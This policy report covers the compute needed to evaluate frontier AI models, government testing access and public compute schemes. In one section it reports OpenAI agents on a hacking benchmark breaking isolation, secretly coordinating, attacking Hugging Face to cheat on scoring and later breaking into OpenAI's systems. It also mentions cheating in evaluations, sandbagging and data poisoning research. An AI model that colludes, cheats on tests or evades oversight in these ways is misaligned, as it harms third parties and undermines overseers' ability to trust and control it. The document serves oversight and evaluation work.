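*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that training thresholds still help identify models to examine but are not enough on their own. It rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference, and finds that 15 have some technology already in commercial use. None would be adequate against a highly capable state that was running the models itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them and agreed on five. Customer checks would be harder for inference than for training, because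 providers handle enormous numbers of small requests, and monitoring them intrudes much more on users' privacy.

Test-time compute gives regulators a new use for national compute totals, which could help them estimate how widely people in a country could run a powerful model. Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. Chips that could run a million copies of an ordinary model would run about 10,000 copies of one that used 100 times as much compute to reason through each task.

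## How much compute it takes to test a frontier model

A model that uses 100 times as much compute to reason through each task costs about 100 times as much to test. A tester who can't afford that has to stop the model early, and may record a failure on a task the model could have completed.

Many tests of dangerous abilities now use agents. An agent trying to break into a computer might scan it for weaknesses, write code, read the error message and try again. Each step is a separate call to the model, which usually has to process the history of the attempt again before it writes anything new. A single attempt can therefore use millions of tokens, even if the agent writes far fewer.

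Evaluators need many tasks, because a result on one task is a poor guide to a general ability. They also repeat each task, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If a model succeeds one time in ten, a single attempt has a 90% chance of missing the ability, and ten attempts still have a 35% chance of missing it.

Grading can take almost no compute. In many hacking exercises, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, and a short program checks the answer. No program can check medical advice that way, so evaluators often use another language model as the judge, which takes more tokens. Evaluators also have to review the transcripts, the full records of what the agents did, to find out why a model failed or whether it cheated. Long runs produce more text than people can read, so evaluators increasingly use models for this too.

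### A cost example

Leaving out grading and reading, the most that a test can cost is:

*tasks × attempts per task × token limit per attempt × price per token*

A test with 100 tasks, 10 attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt could use 50 billion tokens, which would cost $250,000 at an illustrative price of $5 per million. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the same test would cost at most $12,500. Running the test on the model's predecessor as well, for comparison, would double the cost.

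Real bills can be much smaller than the example's $250 per attempt. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports an average cost of about $10 per attempt and a maximum below $60, with the same limit of 50 million tokens. At $10 each, the example's thousand attempts would cost $10,000. Many of AISI's attempts presumably ended before the limit, but even one that used all 50 million tokens cost less than $1.20 per million. This is probably because AI companies charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, which is most of what an agent reads.

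### Hacking tests with larger budgets

Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to run long attempts, because agents tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from mistakes. A larger budget mostly led to more failure. AISI and the security company Irregular tested whether this was still true. Each ran some of its private hacking tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. Both condensed the record of earlier work so that an agent could continue after filling the model's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

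Success rates rose with the token budget for both older and newer models, and the newer ones gained more. AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further point takes more tokens than the last. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so reaching 40% would take around 180 million tokens. A regulator who saw only the 2-million-token result might reasonably conclude that the model was not yet a concern.

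The study covered only hacking. AISI considered its samples large enough to show the effect but too small to give precise success rates. The study also couldn't fully separate the models' contribution from that of the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its memory.

Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $50. The figure is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to finish. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends using the lowest point on this curve to choose a budget. That is a good way to estimate what an attack would cost a criminal who wants value for money. It is less suitable for finding the limit of a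 model's ability, because a government's hackers might pay ten times the lowest cost for one important target.

### Where extra compute helped and where it didn't

AISI researchers then tried the same approach outside hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of OpenAI's GPT-5 models and three of Anthropic's Opus models on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They added earlier AISI results from two hacking benchmarks, for a total of 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

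Each model made ten attempts at every task in the five main benchmarks. In five of the attempts, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right. In the other five, they told it only that they had saved the answer. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Average gain above the usual limit |
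|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Work in a command line | 86 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

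The gains in mathematics and expert knowledge were large on average but varied greatly between models. The gains on the two programming benchmarks were small, but the study raised the limits for these only modestly because evaluators already use large budgets for them. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%.

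HealthBench is the exception. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, although the study allowed over 600 times as many. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying an attack, and a model giving medical advice has nothing comparable to check against. McFadyen and colleagues say the judge or the scaffold may also be responsible.

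Separate attempts did help on HealthBench, where dividing the same total budget between ten short attempts and counting the best one raised the share of tasks with a good answer from 50% to 78%. This increase overstates the practical benefit, because the scoring picks out the best answer and a patient could not. Models on HealthBench sometimes gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

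Dividing the budget also raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. But on FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A tester who always divides the budget could therefore underrate the newest models on long problems.

Telling a model whether its answer was right made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where a larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 points without it. A hacker can realistically get such feedback by seeing whether an attack has worked. A scientist with an open question is much less likely to get it, so results of this kind could overstate what a model would contribute to research.

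Newer models solved harder tasks, and on most benchmarks they also solved them more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, with no clear change on the mathematics or expert knowledge benchmarks. A regulator can't count on better models to reduce the compute needed for testing, particularly since the newest ones gain the most from large token budgets.

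If every attempt in the main experiment had used its full token allowance, the total would have been about 330 billion tokens, or $1.6 million at the illustrative price. The actual total was certainly lower, because on every benchmark except TerminalBench, over 90% of the attempts without feedback ended early when the model was repeating itself.

McFadyen and colleagues used one deliberately simple scaffold, so a more skilled evaluator could probably get higher scores from the same models. The FrontierMath result also depends on only 12 tasks, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

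### Task length and lower bounds

A test that stops while a model is still improving gives only a lower bound on its capability. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving noticeably at 10 million tokens, and on AISI's set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten were still improving at 50 million. Their true limits are higher, but these results don't show by how much.

The gap is clearest in AISI's estimates of time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For hacking tasks, AISI estimates that the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. A regulator who used the smaller budget would have underestimated the horizon by a factor of about seven.

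A fixed limit has this effect because it cuts off the longest tasks first. Across 78 of AISI's hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the tokens an agent needed rose steadily with the time a person would need. AISI's rough guide is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. The Last Ones, an AISI test that simulates a network attack, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode, in which models rebuild existing software from scratch, one model has needed up to a billion tokens to make progress, which would cost $5,000 at the illustrative price.

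The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that time horizons grew about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents...* puts the doubling time at 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

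The LessWrong essay *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...* uses METR's data to show that limiting the spending on each task to 1/32 of what a person would cost barely slowed the trend, with horizons still doubling about every three months. This is compatible with AISI's result, although the two appear to conflict, because the essay's limit rises in proportion to the time a person would need, while AISI's was the same for every task. Together, the results suggest that a tester could save money by setting small budgets for short tasks and large ones for long tasks.

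Evaluators have not agreed on how to report results that depend so much on spending. A common method is to keep raising the budget until the score levels off and report that score, but METR (2026) points out that this fails if the score never levels off. Another is to choose a target score and report the smallest budget at which a model reaches it. A regulator could then learn, for example, how much it costs for a model to complete a particular attack half the time. This method produces no figure for a model that never reaches the target.

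AISI now tests models at several compute budgets and is trying to predict the results of high-compute runs from runs that use less compute. It has also released a free tool, described in AISI's *Optimal stopping*, that ends testing only where the estimates are precise enough.

Falling token prices will help testers less than one might expect. If tokens became ten times cheaper, the $250,000 test would cost $25,000. But a criminal with the same budget could also buy ten times as many tokens, so the tester would have to raise the test's token limit to find out what the criminal could now do.

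### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

Reading a test's transcripts can take more compute than running the test. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. It meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the benchmark was scored so that they could cheat.

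OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compares the transcripts alone to about 10,000 novels.

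The researchers had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and estimate that they used about $400,000 of OpenAI credits, which the company supplied free. At $5 per million tokens, $400,000 buys 80 billion tokens. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, reading all of them once would take 6.5 billion tokens, so the credits would cover about 12 readings. An investigator needs several readings because each new question may require another search through the same transcripts.

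Money alone would not have been enough, because the researchers also needed access that an ordinary customer with $400,000 might not have had. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. It also switched off filters that would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from analysing hacking, which the researchers describe as crucial to their work.

GPT-5.6 Sol often read the transcripts poorly. It missed a large amount of data for an early chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the researchers could not rule out that it had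 lied to them. They noticed no specific lies but were not confident that they would have.

### Who pays and who controls access

METR took no payment from OpenAI, though its standard policy allows it to accept free credits. Free credits still create a conflict of interest, because an investigator who expects to need more later has a reason to avoid offending the company. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI, and one investigation already cost...* (2026) notes that the same company supplied the tool, funded the investigation and was its subject. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports the researchers' own warning that relying on AI could weaken the investigation.

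OpenAI's control over access probably threatened the investigation's independence more than its credits did. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, chose which data to share and could remove any non-public information from the report. The researchers could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. The investigation also excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face should be ringing alarm bells* (2026) describes criticism of these limits and of the short time on site, although OpenAI twice invited the researchers back after originally planning for only two days.

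METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this pressure affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They also say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it. Public money for the tokens would not have relieved the pressure, because METR would still have needed OpenAI's permission to see the transcripts.

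The best argument for accepting the credits is that without them the investigation would probably have been much smaller. The three researchers say the work would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI, and their spending came to about $22,000 a day each. Even at OpenAI, according to TNW's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the median researcher was using just over $600 of tokens a day by mid-August, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Few nonprofits or universities could pay that much to investigate a single incident, though supplying the tokens probably cost OpenAI well under the list price.

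A government could pay for the tokens itself, or charge developers a fee and use it to pay testers. Albergotti thinks adequate oversight tools may need government-sized support. California's legislature passed a bill in August 2026 to certify independent testers of frontier models, but according to TNW, it leaves open who will pay for their compute.

Public money could also pay for a different company's model to read the transcripts, which would remove the worry that GPT-5.6 Sol was covering for other copies of itself. But OpenAI would have to agree to send the transcripts to a competitor's service or to a machine outside its control. It might well refuse, since it protected its intellectual property by letting the researchers publish only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

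## What a government can test on its own machines

A government can own thousands of accelerators and still be unable to run a closed-weight model on them, because the developer keeps the weights (the trained parameters) to itself. Developers have good reason to do so, since anyone who copied the weights could run the model indefinitely, outside the developer's control. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored as 8-bit numbers, take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. So a government normally has to test a closed model by sending questions to the developer's servers, which requires the developer's permission and, for a large test, a big token budget or free credits.

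The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both kinds of model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its staff downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June, and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud-based servers. They did the same with models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, but had to use online services for the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the comparison.

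Running an open-weight model does not require a supercomputer. A model with 700 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 700 gigabytes, so it fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory. Extra servers would let a tester run more attempts at once. The description "cloud-based" suggests that CAISI rented its servers, which contained Nvidia H200, B200 and B300 chips.

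### Tests of open-weight models

CAISI avoided Z.ai's online service, so Z.ai never received the test questions. This matters when the questions concern weapons or when CAISI wants to reuse them. A developer also can't change or withdraw a model that a tester has downloaded.

A tester who has a model's weights can disconnect the whole experiment from the internet. AISI disclosed that agents in a routine hacking test in 2026 took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it then tightened its security. A closed model is harder to isolate because the tester's machines have to exchange text with the developer's servers throughout the test.

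A government that hosts a model itself can also get wrong results by setting it up incorrectly. CAISI ran an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, which takes half the memory of the 16-bit original, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. To check the set-up, CAISI repeated two tests that Z.ai had published and got matching results. On mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

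These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking exercises) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (translating programs, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
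| GPQA Diamond (science questions, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 was level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on the science questions but 19 points behind on PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, so no developer could have trained on it. Z.ai had placed its model roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. This is a good argument for governments to write their own tests, although the public tests may also have become too easy to separate the models.

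CAISI combined its results with a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model gets an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the difference determines the chance of success:

*probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))*

On CAISI's charts, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time. GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. A single ability score doesn't show differences between subjects, and GLM-5.2 was much closer to the best models in mathematics than in programming.

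### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

The UK's AISI reached a similar estimate for hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

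AISI also gave each model ten runs at The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated network attack. With up to 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model of its time.

AISI estimated from these results that the gap between open and closed models is four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The evidence that the gap is narrowing is moderate. AISI tested only two recent open models for the new estimate, and it considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap could be smaller.

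The gap may widen. The closed models that matched GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, well above GLM-5.2, but the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

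The gap also varies by subject. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across a range of subjects, while AISI put the gap at five months on short hacking tasks.

These tests are mainly useful to a regulator as a warning about what anyone will soon be able to run without restrictions. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused during ten tasks that involved writing working attacks. CAISI points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals, so misuse is at least as easy as prompt-based tests suggest.

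Governments also test for things that have little to do with danger. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

### Research that needs the weights

CAISI did not test any models with their built-in refusals removed. An evaluator could use public accelerators to do this, by fine-tuning an open-weight model on examples of compliance, repeating the test and seeing how much more help the model gave. AISI has studied a related protection, in which developers remove dangerous material from the data before training a model. In October 2026, it reported that this worked well for open-weight protein models but might not survive fine-tuning.

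Access to weights also lets researchers study a model's internal activity, the numbers the network computes between receiving a question and producing an answer. One method is to record this activity while the model gives honest and dishonest answers, then train a small program, called a probe, to tell the two apart. This method doesn't work through an ordinary interface, which returns only text. AISI says some of its Model Transparency team's work needs access to weights. AISI has also compared ten ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

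Other experiments require training a model from scratch, for instance to learn how much corrupted training data it takes to plant a hidden behaviour. A study by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, suggested that such data poisoning might be easier than researchers had believed.

Using small models keeps the compute needed for this kind of work low. By the Commission's formula, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. One H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit speed would finish in about three and a half days, and a hundred H100s could train a hundred such models in the same time, each with a different amount of corrupted data. But a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as many tokens, would occupy all hundred chips for just as long. Researchers can therefore study how a behaviour arises in many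 small models, but they then have to argue that the result holds for models that take thousands of times more compute to train.

Public machines could also run the models that read transcripts. Evaluators need the help, since AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. AISI has released two free tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, for examining what agents did. Running an open-weight model on a government server would keep sensitive transcripts private and avoid per-token fees, but the model would probably read them less well than the best closed models.

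A government can repeat a developer's published experiments on public machines only if the developer has released enough information about them. CAISI's check of Z.ai's scores is a modest example. AISI went further in October 2026 by testing whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If agents can do this reliably, withholding a tool's weights offers less protection than its developer might hope.

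### Three routes to a closed model

An evaluator can test a closed model through the interface customers use, through deeper access on the developer's premises or systems, or by having the weights moved to a secure government facility.

| Route | What an evaluator can test | What the developer can observe | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | The model and safeguards that customers get | Every question and answer | Secret test questions reach the developer |
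| Deeper access through the developer | Unreleased or unprotected versions, and internal records | Nearly everything the evaluator does | Someone leaks confidential material or misuses an unprotected model |
| Weights in a government facility | Anything the weights allow, including internal activity and fine-tuning | What the agreement lets it see | Someone steals the weights |

Access through the developer's ordinary interface is the easiest to arrange, but the developer's filters can stop a test before it shows what the model could do. CAISI therefore measured the abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on versions with those filters switched off. It tested safeguards on the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The same kind of connection can give very different access, depending on what the developer has agreed to.

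Such agreements have become common in the United States. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.)

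Anthropic has given British and American government testers prototypes of its safeguards, descriptions of their design and a list of known weaknesses, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Testers could practise on an unprotected model and then attack better-protected ones. Britain's AISI has also tested the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own agents, which ordinary customers could not do. METR and Redwood Research likewise had deep access when they investigated OpenAI's agents.

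Moving a model's weights onto government machines would give evaluators the most freedom. They could examine internal activity or fine-tune the model, and they would not have to show the developer any of their questions. But the government would have to protect the weights from rival companies and foreign intelligence services, so a university supercomputer with hundreds of outside users would be a poor place to keep them.

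### Closed models in government facilities

The US government has put a closed model's weights on its own supercomputer, but there is no public evidence that it or any other government has used this arrangement to evaluate a model. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, which has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips and is on a classified network. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) reports that an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases.

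Los Alamos described o3 as a tool for national security research on subjects such as the ageing of plutonium. It also said that earlier projects with OpenAI had assessed the reasoning of the company's models, but it did not say that those projects ran on Venado.

The arrangement also kept OpenAI involved. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* provided for selective review of how the laboratories used the model, and for advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. A government that wanted to evaluate a model without the developer observing would need different terms. It would also have to find time on the machine, and the Los Alamos official quoted in *Teun van der Weij’s Shortform* recalled that demand for o3 was immediately overwhelming.

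The closest known case involves the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that looks after US nuclear weapons. From April 2024, its specialists tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic says that NNSA staff tested its models in a secure environment for a year before the two began developing protections together. A secure environment can be a commercial cloud that the government has cleared for classified work, so testing in one does not establish that NNSA held the weights or owned the machines.

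CAISI's 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, and the same caution applies. CAISI may not be responsible for classified work anyway. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes the body under its new name, gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations.

Specialised software might eventually reduce the need to choose between exposing a model's weights and the test questions. In principle, a sealed computing environment could run a secret test on a secret model and release only the score. NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for using data without revealing it.

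### Independence and staff

Public compute makes an evaluator fully independent of the developer only when the weights are already public. Z.ai, for example, could not have stopped CAISI from testing GLM-5.2 or delayed the results. With a closed model, a government that owned its machines would not need the developer's hardware or tokens, but the developer would still decide whether to supply the weights, which version to send and when to replace it. CAISI's agreements with American developers are voluntary, so a law requiring access would do more for its independence than another thousand chips would.

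An evaluator that is independent of developers can still face political pressure. When CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." CAISI's current duties include helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. This is a reason to want more than one government running such tests, though it doesn't make CAISI's measurements wrong, and AISI's separate results for hacking agree with them fairly well.

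For many tests of abilities, compute is also a small part of the cost. At advertised prices, AISI's 100-million-token runs of The Last Ones cost roughly $85 each with Opus 4.6, or about $850 for ten. AISI's 70 short tasks, at five attempts each, could use at most 875 million tokens, which would cost about $740 at the same average price. Training experiments need accelerators of their own, but a shortage of chips would not stop a government from making this particular comparison.

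The people who design the tests are harder to find. The United States draws on defence, energy, homeland security, intelligence and health agencies for them, through a group described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private question sets that test scientific knowledge, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with over 280 open-ended questions and scores from PhD-level specialists for comparison. AISI also had researchers try some AI-written biology protocols in a laboratory, which takes trained biologists and would go no faster with more accelerators.

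## How public compute is supplied, and the conditions on its use

Governments that want to give evaluators and independent researchers access to accelerators can buy the machines, pay part of the cost of renting them, persuade companies to donate computing time, or connect data centres that belong to many owners. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, compared programmes in several countries and found that most combine public and private provision. Academic researchers are still the main users of many of these programmes.

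The choice matters for oversight because it affects who keeps the records of what users do:

| Method | Who pays | Who decides on access | How fast it can grow | What the government can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned machines | Government | A public body | Slowly, since buying a machine can take years | Applications and records of every job |
| Subsidised rental | Government and user | Government approves users, and providers supply the chips | Quickly, if providers have chips to spare | Who gets a subsidy and for how much compute |
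| Donated capacity | Companies, with some public money | A public body, within the donors' limits | As fast as donors agree to give | Applications, while donors hold records for their own clouds |
| Coordination of many owners | Owners, governments and users | Local owners or the network's operator | Quickly, where data centres have idle chips | Jobs that go through the network |

A government that owns the compute gets the fullest view of who uses it, but has to choose the hardware well in advance. If it subsidizes compute instead, others make that choice and take on some of the financial risk. Davies and Vipra point out that subsidies also give public bodies less control over the machines and what people do with them.

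### The EU's AI factories and gigafactories

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU), through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers, is the EU's main supplier of public compute. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) puts its budget at about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. The JU has deployed 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 AI factories, which offer supercomputer time and technical help, according to its *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

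Time on the AI factories' machines is free, and applicants choose a route based on how much they need. The smallest allocations are for beginners, and EuroHPC JU checks applications for them within two working days. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours over three months, with approval within four working days. (A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.) Larger projects can run for up to a year.

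Fifty thousand GPU-hours is enough to run about 23 GPUs for three months. If they were H100s at 40% of their 16-bit speed, they could perform about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the AI Act's threshold. That is still enough for many tests of open-weight models. A server with eight GPUs, which can run a model with 700 billion parameters, would use about 17,000 GPU-hours in three months. The quick approval would also suit an evaluator who wanted to test a newly released model. However, the Fast Lane is intended for start-ups and other small companies, so a small testing firm might qualify where a university would not.

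The planned gigafactories are much larger. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, reports that up to seven sites would each have at least 100,000 advanced chips and would together more than double the EU's AI compute. Governments would contribute about €10 billion and private investors €20 billion.

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) allows the EU to pay up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment and requires one or more participating countries to at least match its contribution. The group of companies behind the site pays the rest, plus all the running costs. Governments can instead commit to buying an equivalent amount of computing time. EuroHPC JU expects to spread these payments over about five years.

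Governments get computing time in proportion to what they pay. If the EU and the member states each paid 17%, they would together control about a third of a site's time, equivalent to full-time use of 34,000 out of 100,000 chips. Each country would allocate its own share. The companies could sell the other two-thirds.

The EU's AI gigafactory programme is behind schedule. Bids were due on November 12, 2026, but the Commission moved the deadline to December 3 after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) extends the deadline for one of the call's two parts to February 4, 2027, to give member states time to complete their budgets. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026)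 reports that the other part now closes on December 30. The EU would provide up to €500 million per site under one part and €1 billion under the other.

In July, Stan found that governments had committed only about €1 billion of the planned €10 billion. Most of the public money is due to come from the EU budget that starts in 2028. EuroHPC JU expects sites to open within 18 months of selection, so even without further delays, evaluators are unlikely to be able to use them before the second half of 2028.

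### Subsidised and donated compute

India relies mainly on subsidised rental. Under the IndiaAI Mission, approved users choose the chips or cloud service they need and apply for a subsidy. Davies and Vipra say these users are usually researchers, non-profits or government organisations. By late 2025, the government said participating companies were offering about 38,000 GPUs at an average subsidised price of around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) per GPU-hour. At that price, 50,000 GPU-hours would cost about 3.3 million rupees, whereas an AI factory would provide them free.

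*Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) puts the Indian subsidies at $600 million and lists a ban on reselling the compute. The ban probably exists to stop people profiting from the subsidy, but it also helps oversight because it bars approved users from selling compute to people the government hasn't checked. Some Chinese cities similarly offer vouchers that cut the price of compute for AI start-ups and researchers by 40–50%.

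India has also tried state ownership. An earlier public system, AIRAWAT, offered start-ups discounted compute in a central facility, partly to avoid dependence on Amazon and Microsoft. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) describes AIRAWAT's capacity as tiny compared with that of large technology companies, but still attractive because demand for compute far exceeded supply.

The best-known example of donated capacity is the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, which combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in contributions from companies. Donations can make compute available quickly without a large public budget, but donors can decline to renew them. An evaluator who uses a company's donated cloud time to test that company's models has the same conflict of interest that METR had with OpenAI's credits. The company may also be able to see when and how heavily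 the evaluator uses its machines.

### China's national computing network

The Chinese state builds its own machines and is also trying to coordinate data centres that belong to many owners. Nagar and Eaves describe a national programme, launched in 2021, to direct scarce computing power to the most valuable uses. One part, the China Computing Net, links AI computing centres, data centres and supercomputers into a grid from which researchers can buy time, much as they buy electricity. Huawei and the state-run Peng Cheng Laboratory lead this work.

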